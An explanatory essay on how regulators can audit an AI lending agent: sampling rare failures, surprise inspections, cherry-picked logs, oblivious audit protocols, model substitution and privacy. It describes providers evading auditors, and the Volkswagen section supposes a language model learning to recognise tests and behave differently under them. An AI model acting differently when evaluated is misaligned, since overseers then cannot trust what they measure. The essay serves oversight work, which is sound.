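If the inspector reads 200 transcripts without a detector, they have a 7% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 35.2 times per 100,000 replies. In a demonstration with 20 replies, the chance is 0.7%, even if the company chooses the questions fairly. Inspectors can learn how a system works from demonstrations, but they need logs that cover months of use for evidence about rare failures.

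### Notice before a visit

A company that knows when inspectors are coming can tidy up before they arrive. American drug factories generally get no warning, while foreign ones have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The GAO was also concerned that inspectors abroad relied on interpreters supplied by the factory. An inspector who can't read a settings page would similarly rely on the lender's engineer to explain it.

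In 2025, the FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, said it would carry out more unannounced inspections abroad. It later reported that the share of inspections that were unannounced had risen from 47% to 87% in India and from 19% to 61% in China between the 2025 fiscal year and the part of 2026 it had counted.

Those figures measure how often inspectors arrived unannounced, not whether they found more problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for an Australian study, cites a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. Australia still made short-notice assessments compulsory. Surprise probably matters more when inspecting software, because a lender can change a threshold in seconds, whereas retraining a hospital's nurses takes more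 than a week.

An inspector who arrives unannounced may not get complete records. The only engineer who can export the logs may be on holiday, and OpenAI needed several weeks to assemble a nearly complete set of transcripts for its investigators. A regulator can often avoid choosing between surprise and complete records by first ordering the company to preserve its records, then giving a few days' notice and asking mainly about the period before the order. A reliable change history would show if the company changed a threshold the day after the regulator's letter arrived.

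### Logs that the company selects

If the lender picks the conversations, the inspector's calculations no longer apply, because they require a random sample. The inspector can fix this by asking for an index of every conversation and choosing from it with their own random numbers.

The index may be incomplete, so the inspector should also trace a random sample of rescheduled loans back to their conversations. If all 100 loans in a sample have one, the inspector can be 95% confident that at least 97% of rescheduled loans do. This takes the lender's staff perhaps a few hours. But it can't reveal a missing conversation that left no trace elsewhere, such as one in which the agent gave bad advice and changed nothing in the account.

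Companies can also be selective about which model they present. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that trains many models and discloses only one that looks good. An auditor with the code and data could retrain that model and get the same result without learning about the others. The paper suggests combining audits of code and data with pre-registration, in which the developer records in advance how it will choose a model.

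An inspector and a company could likewise agree in writing on the dates, the channels and the definition of a failure before anyone opens the logs. This would make the inspection less flexible, and inspectors often learn what to ask only after they arrive. They can still amend the plan if they record what they changed and when. Williams and colleagues did this with their forecasts for GPT-5.4, and disclosed later correcting a copying error that had favoured their own method.

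### The Volkswagen comparison

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that fully engaged the emissions controls only during official tests. The cars passed in the laboratory, where they ran on rollers. Researchers from West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation put portable measuring equipment in cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law in September 2015, and the European Commission introduced compulsory on-road measurement for new car models in 2016.

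The Volkswagen case is a good argument for measuring a product in ordinary use, but this is harder with AI. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, and investigators could look for the code. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no particular line of code responsible.

A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, and an instrument can measure them in grams, so testing a few cars on long drives was enough to check their emissions. If an AI system makes a false statement once in 3,000 replies, finding one requires collecting thousands of replies and judging each of them.

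Volkswagen couldn't tell which of the cars it had sold had an emissions-measuring device in the boot. An AI service runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives the inspector's questions and may be able to recognise them. Logs of real customers' conversations are the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road, but the provider holds those too.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

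A company that can see a regulator's searches can change what the regulator finds. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta did this when Japanese officials were looking for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta monitored the terms they used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to prevent a company from passing a fairness audit by falsifying some of its classifier's answers. The classifier answers yes or no. Suppose the auditor sends 400 cases, 200 from each of two groups. Falsifying one answer changes that group's rate of yes answers by half a percentage point, so two false answers could hide a gap of one percentage point.

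Their protocol has four parts:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later without detection.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection by *private information retrieval*, a technique that keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor took.
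4. The auditor includes some check cases whose correct outputs it already knows, perhaps from using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. A mismatch reveals manipulation.

A company that wanted to cheat would now have to falsify answers throughout the candidate set. If it changed m of the N answers, and the auditor had k check cases that each went unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching it would be

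1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k.

This is the sampling formula again, with false answers in place of failures.

Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to three datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its model's unfairness. With 50 check cases, keeping the selection secret raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for racial differences in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The chance rose from 20% to 36% for gender differences in a credit-card dataset, and only from 1.5% to 2.8% for HateDay, a collection of social media posts in which one group was very small.

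These percentages are calculated, not observed in a real attempt to deceive an auditor. The 90% also assumes that the company changes 156 answers, enough to remove the racial gap, although it needed to hide only half of it. The paper proves that this many changes would be enough to pass, but doesn't prove that fewer would fail, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

The method needs a regulator that can impose it, candidate cases that resemble real ones, and trustworthy answers to the check cases. Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte database takes about an eighth of a second, and the auditor doesn't need to see the model's internals, as it would to use the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to spot swapped responses. But the method suits a hiring tool much better than the lender's agent, whose replies are free text and depend on a customer's account.

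### Is it the model that the auditor tested?

A provider may serve a different model from the one it names. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained version or another company's model, and the substitution may be unintentional.

Outsiders can send the same questions to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then compare the answers statistically. *CertClaim* (2026) argues that many such methods use a reference copy in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt or sampling settings can appear to be cheating. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that other techniques need access that outside auditors lack.

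An inspector with legal powers could ask for a *hash* of the weights on each server. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. If the hash matches that of the audited model, the weights are the same. The inspector would still need to watch someone calculate the hash on the machines that serve customers, and the lender would need its AI supplier's help. The prompt, filters and threshold need separate hashes or dated exports.

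### Updates after the inspectors leave

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly an audit goes out of date. The study asked language models how much to invest in start-ups that were identical except for their founders' names and universities. It made 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

A year later, Facchini could repeat the 2025 audit on only one of its four models. Providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service that Facchini had used. The remaining model, GPT-4.1, kept its name and received identical prompts, but its overall pattern of bias had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. The evidence for the overall change is stronger than for either of these individual changes, neither of which passed the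 strictest test. Facchini also had no server record from 2025 confirming which model had answered.

Some findings lasted, such as the bias towards founders from elite universities, which appeared in every model in every run. But the replacement for DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those founders a much smaller bonus and funded them much more often. A regulator relying on the old audit would have looked for the bias in the bonus rather than in the funding decisions.

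Some providers promised no notice of changes, while others promised up to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised. By comparison, New York's hiring audits remain valid for up to a year.

Facchini recommends including a version record with every reply and doing a new audit whenever the model changes. The version record would cost little, but repeated audits could become expensive for a system that changes as often as the lender's. One compromise is to run a short automatic test after every edit, and a full audit when the test results shift or the supplier replaces the model.

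### Staff who know that someone is watching

People prepare for inspections as well. In *What Impact Does Accreditation Have on Workplaces?*, healthcare workers described working extra hours before an inspection and changing shifts to avoid the inspectors, while managers restricted leave. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* found that a hospital's measured performance rose before its accreditation survey and fell immediately afterwards.

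An inspector watching the lender's hardship team would probably see a fully staffed office and careful decisions. Timestamps from earlier cases can show whether that is normal. If staff spend four minutes on each case during the visit but spent 40 seconds the month before, the 40-second figure is the better guide to how well they usually check the agent's work.

This kind of analysis is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may reasonably fear that their manager will use it against them. The inspector can reduce that risk by reporting figures only for the team as a whole. Team figures would hide one officer who approves everything, but they are usually enough to assess the lender's controls, which is the inspector's purpose.

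### Reading other people's conversations

Customers who write to a lender may mention an illness, a divorce or a gambling problem. If they expect officials to read their messages, some may stop asking for help. An inspector therefore needs a reason for each conversation they read, even if they have a legal right to read them all.

A sensible arrangement is for the company to run the inspector's detector over all the logs on the company's own computers. The inspector then reads the flagged conversations and a small random sample, with names and account numbers removed. At the lower failure rate in the table, the inspector would read about 200 flagged replies out of 196,000, or one in 1,000. The inspector still has to confirm that the detector ran on all the logs. Removing names also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because the details of an unusual life can identify someone.

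Companies often go further and release only totals. Williams and colleagues, for example, published only aggregate rates. They used conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats. People who refuse permission or choose a temporary chat may ask about more sensitive things, so the rates may not apply to them.

An overall failure rate can also hide which customers are affected. Suppose that the lender's agent fails 1% of customers. It could be failing all groups at the same rate, or it could be failing 10.5% of the 5% who write in their second language and 0.5% of everyone else. Pinterest's system can break down a single sample by country or by part of the site, and a regulator could ask for the same. But estimates for small groups are uncertain, and a table with very small groups may identify people.

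Privacy protections make rare failures especially hard to detect. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can tell whether a given person's data is included. At one fairly strict setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 35 failures in 100,000 replies would still be roughly visible, but a count of two would be lost in the noise. A rule against publishing any count below ten would also hide the count of two.

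Removing identities can also break the link between one customer's conversations. An inspector might then see five harmless exchanges and miss that the agent had promised the same person a referral in each. The company could keep the conversations linked by replacing each customer's name with a random code. But a longer linked history makes the customer easier to identify, so such records should stay on the company's premises and the inspector should read only a few.
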